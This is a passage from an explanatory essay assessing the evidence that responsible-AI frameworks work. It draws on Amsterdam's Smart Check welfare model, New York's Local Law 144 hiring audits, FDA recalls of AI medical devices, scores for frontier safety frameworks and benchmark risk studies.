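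To correct the bias, the developers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among cases that had not, they did the reverse. This made the model less likely to treat facts associated with a foreign nationality as warning signs. In tests, the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But Lighthouse Reports found that the first version had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that reweighting widened this gap. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

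In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, this time with real consequences. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also sent more applications for investigation than the caseworkers had, and was no better at picking out the ones that deserved it.

The model probably flagged too many people because the developers set the score that triggers a flag too low, since more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary work. The developers could easily have raised that score. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women. A gap at least that large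 would occur by chance about one time in 13 if the model treated the sexes alike.

Members of the team wanted another year to refine the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte's contract.

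### Two readings of the decision to stop

Critics see Smart Check as a failure of the whole responsible-AI method. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, said it had used every available tool and still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee that represents benefit recipients, had asked the city to end the project. It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables from the model in response to the council's comments but continued the project.

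In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic fairness at Eindhoven University of Technology, says the only way to stop discrimination is to address its deeper causes. She suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud. One Amsterdam council member similarly wondered whether the money could have paid for more personal contact between staff and residents.

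Others think the framework worked, because it led Amsterdam to reject the model. The city decided in advance that the model had to be both fair and more effective than caseworkers, tested it, and stopped when it was neither. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested its own welfare model for disproportionate flagging, and suspended the model only after the newsroom's investigation. France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias either.

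The events fit this second reading better, but the credit belongs to the live pilot and to a politician who had to defend its results. The paperwork completed before the pilot was favourable. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing cases. A city that completed the same assessments but skipped the pilot would probably have gone ahead.

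Amsterdam also returned to relying on the caseworkers whose bias it had measured. It has several times postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. The framework changed what the city deployed but left the causes of unfair investigations in place.

### A law that lets employers decide whether it applies

New York City requires by law the kind of testing that Amsterdam did by choice. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify applicants. For each race and sex, the audit reports an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, below the regulators' 0.8 rule of thumb. But the law sets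 no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish that result and keep using the tool.

Few employers have published audits or notices. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in total. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies.

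Nobody can tell from these numbers how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgement. Two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. A missing audit may mean that a company is breaking the law, has no such tool, or has decided its tool doesn't count. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

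Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a low published ratio could become evidence in one. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

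Even an honestly published ratio can mislead, because applicants often leave out their race or sex. Suppose a tool advances 250 of 500 men and 225 of 500 women, a ratio of 0.9. If another 100 women did not give their sex and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues found that such missing data could often have hidden a ratio below 0.8.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit in which the state comptroller called New York City's enforcement of the law "ineffective". City officials had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department.

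The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department generally, with more money and staff. Progress on the city's own AI has been slower. In City & State (2026), a spokesperson pointed to a record number of tools in the city's annual list, but Smart Cities Dive reports that a follow-up audit found the process for assessing the tools' risks was still in development in April.

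Local Law 144 changed deployment in at least one case. An employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. It is unclear whether its applicants are better off, since the law requires no audit of human recruiters. Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can know whether the law has reduced discrimination. The law's record is good evidence that employers tend not to follow a rule they can opt out of, but it shows little about what audits would achieve if every employer had to publish them.

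### Recalls of medical devices

Medical devices allow a more useful comparison, because public records show which products were clinically tested and which were later recalled. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears nearly all AI devices through a route called 510(k), which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer does not have to test the device on new patients first. The title of one recent paper, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, gives an idea of the result.

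*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices were involved in 182 recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after the researchers adjusted for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance.

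A newer study of 903 devices, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern but a less certain link. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical study and 7.8% for those without. But for a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped heavily. Much of the raw difference may therefore come from the kind of device. Products that combined software with hardware, for instance, had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone.

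Neither study can show that testing prevented recalls. Testing may expose faults before release, but careful manufacturers may also be more likely both to test a device and to build it well. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that 13 of 43 recalled devices had a clinical study, and only four of those 13 came with details of the study's design. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of faults, because somebody has to notice a fault before a company can recall the product, and a hospital that monitors its devices badly will report fewer problems.

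The newer study also linked recalls to people using the software in ways its manufacturer did not expect. A test on stored scans would miss these problems, but a trial with working clinicians might find them. If regulators want testing to reduce recalls, they may need to require a particular kind of test.

### What AI companies promise

Developers of the most capable models write their own frameworks, which describe how they will handle catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 of these documents for SaferAI, a research organisation. It scored each company on 65 weighted criteria drawn from AI risk management and from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

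| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for matching the best company on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. Lack of knowledge therefore can't explain all of the low scores. It may explain more of the low scores in analysis, where copying every best practice would score only 39%, than in governance, where companies could adopt practices from banks and airlines. Yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

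Many of the commitments leave the company free to decide how to act. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. Several measure risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had become weaker between versions without a clear justification. California's law on advanced AI allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. The fines give companies some reason to keep their commitments, but may also encourage them to make weaker ones.

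These scores measure what companies wrote, and their practice could be better or worse. The researchers mostly scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they took their standard largely from a proposal led by one of them, Siméon Campos. The assessment dates from December 2025, so it does not reflect later revisions. Reviews of a company's practice, such as METR's of Anthropic, come closer to measuring an effect, but they depend on what the company lets the reviewers see.

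### Thresholds and tests

Company frameworks often use capability thresholds, which require certain safeguards once a model can do some dangerous task. Capability is easier to test than risk, but risk also depends on how many people would attempt the harm, how far the model would help them, and how well the safeguards hold. Without an estimate of these, nobody can tell whether a threshold keeps the risk at an acceptable level. All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating what level of risk they would accept. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it approved its AI assistant for passing a pharmacology exam and never counted the wrong doses that reached patients.

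The tests themselves may also be unreliable. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applied NIST's risk management process to 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone deciding whether to use a model. For example, its questions might leave out important uses, or developers might train on the answers. The paper also listed 196 measures that reduce these risks.

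Their scoring system, BenchRisk, gives each problem a severity between 0 and 1 and starts by assuming the problem will happen. A benchmark earns points for measures that make the problem less likely or less severe. For example, if developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, they can keep adjusting a model until it scores well. McGregor and colleagues rate the severity of this problem at 0.8. Restricting access cuts its likelihood by 70%, so the remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points. All 26 benchmarks had significant risk in at least one of five areas: coverage, clarity, consistency, correctness and how long the results stay valid.

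BenchRisk depends on expert judgement too. When five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 measures. They worked from public documents, so a benchmark's owners might know of precautions the documents don't mention. Still, if a developer "measures" a risk under a framework that doesn't specify how reliable the measurement must be, the resulting number may be of little use.

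Ziosi and colleagues divide the unsolved problems in managing the risks of advanced AI into three kinds: those where scientists have not agreed on an answer, those where AI companies' practices do not fit established risk management or even undermine it, and those where people agree on what to do but do it badly. Each kind needs a different remedy. Benchmarks need research because nobody yet has a dependable way to convert a test score into a probability of harm. A company that judges its own risk by its competitors' has departed from the usual practice of setting a risk tolerance, but could set one now. A working hotline would have fixed the misrouted calls in New York, without research or a new standard.

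### Whether it is too early to judge

Defenders of frameworks can reply that this evidence is thin because the frameworks are new and mostly voluntary, and because the EU's binding duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation. Waymo's record suggests that a company can manage a fallible system well when a regulator controls where it operates and outsiders can count the crashes.

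This is a good reason not to conclude that frameworks fail, but a weaker reason to expect evidence of success to appear with time, because time helps only if someone records what happens. Local Law 144 is compulsory and more than three years old, but its effect is still unknown because the city has no central collection of audits or list of the tools in use. The FDA has regulated devices for decades, but researchers still have to infer the value of testing from recalls.

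Organisations that adopt a voluntary framework are probably more careful to begin with, so they may have fewer failures whether or not the framework helps. If organisations instead adopt one after a scandal, they may have more failures even if it does help. Because of these selection effects, a simple comparison of adopters with everyone else could overstate or understate the framework's effect.

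### A study that could show an effect

Random assignment would address selection bias. A health service planning to introduce a framework in 40 hospitals could choose 20 at random to start first and use the others as a comparison. Reviewers who did not know which hospital a note came from would count harmful errors in samples from both groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of notes with harmful errors from 5% to 4%, they would need to read nearly 7,000 notes from each group, and more if notes from the same hospital resembled one another. This is expensive, but a health service that is about to pay for the framework in all 40 hospitals may find it worthwhile.

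Regulators usually cannot assign a law at random, but researchers could still have measured the effect of Local Law 144 by sending matched applications to employers in New York and in a similar city, before and after the law began. The applications would differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex. If the gap in interview rates fell from 3 percentage points to 1 in New York and from 3 to 2.5 in the other city, the law's estimated effect would be the difference between the two falls, or 1.5 percentage points. This method needs no cooperation from employers. It would underestimate the effect if software vendors responded to the law by improving their tools everywhere.

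The AI Act offers another chance to measure this effect, because its duties for listed uses such as recruitment begin in December 2027. Researchers would need to start measuring now, since they can't collect a baseline afterwards. Amsterdam's test of its caseworkers is a good model for this. Its pilot is a weaker one because it may have lacked a human result for comparison. Lighthouse Reports writes that the algorithm had replaced the caseworkers' screening by then, although the Pulitzer Center article describes people reviewing the same applications.

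Any of these studies should also test the model without its filters and human checks, to find out whether the framework changed the model itself or only these safeguards.
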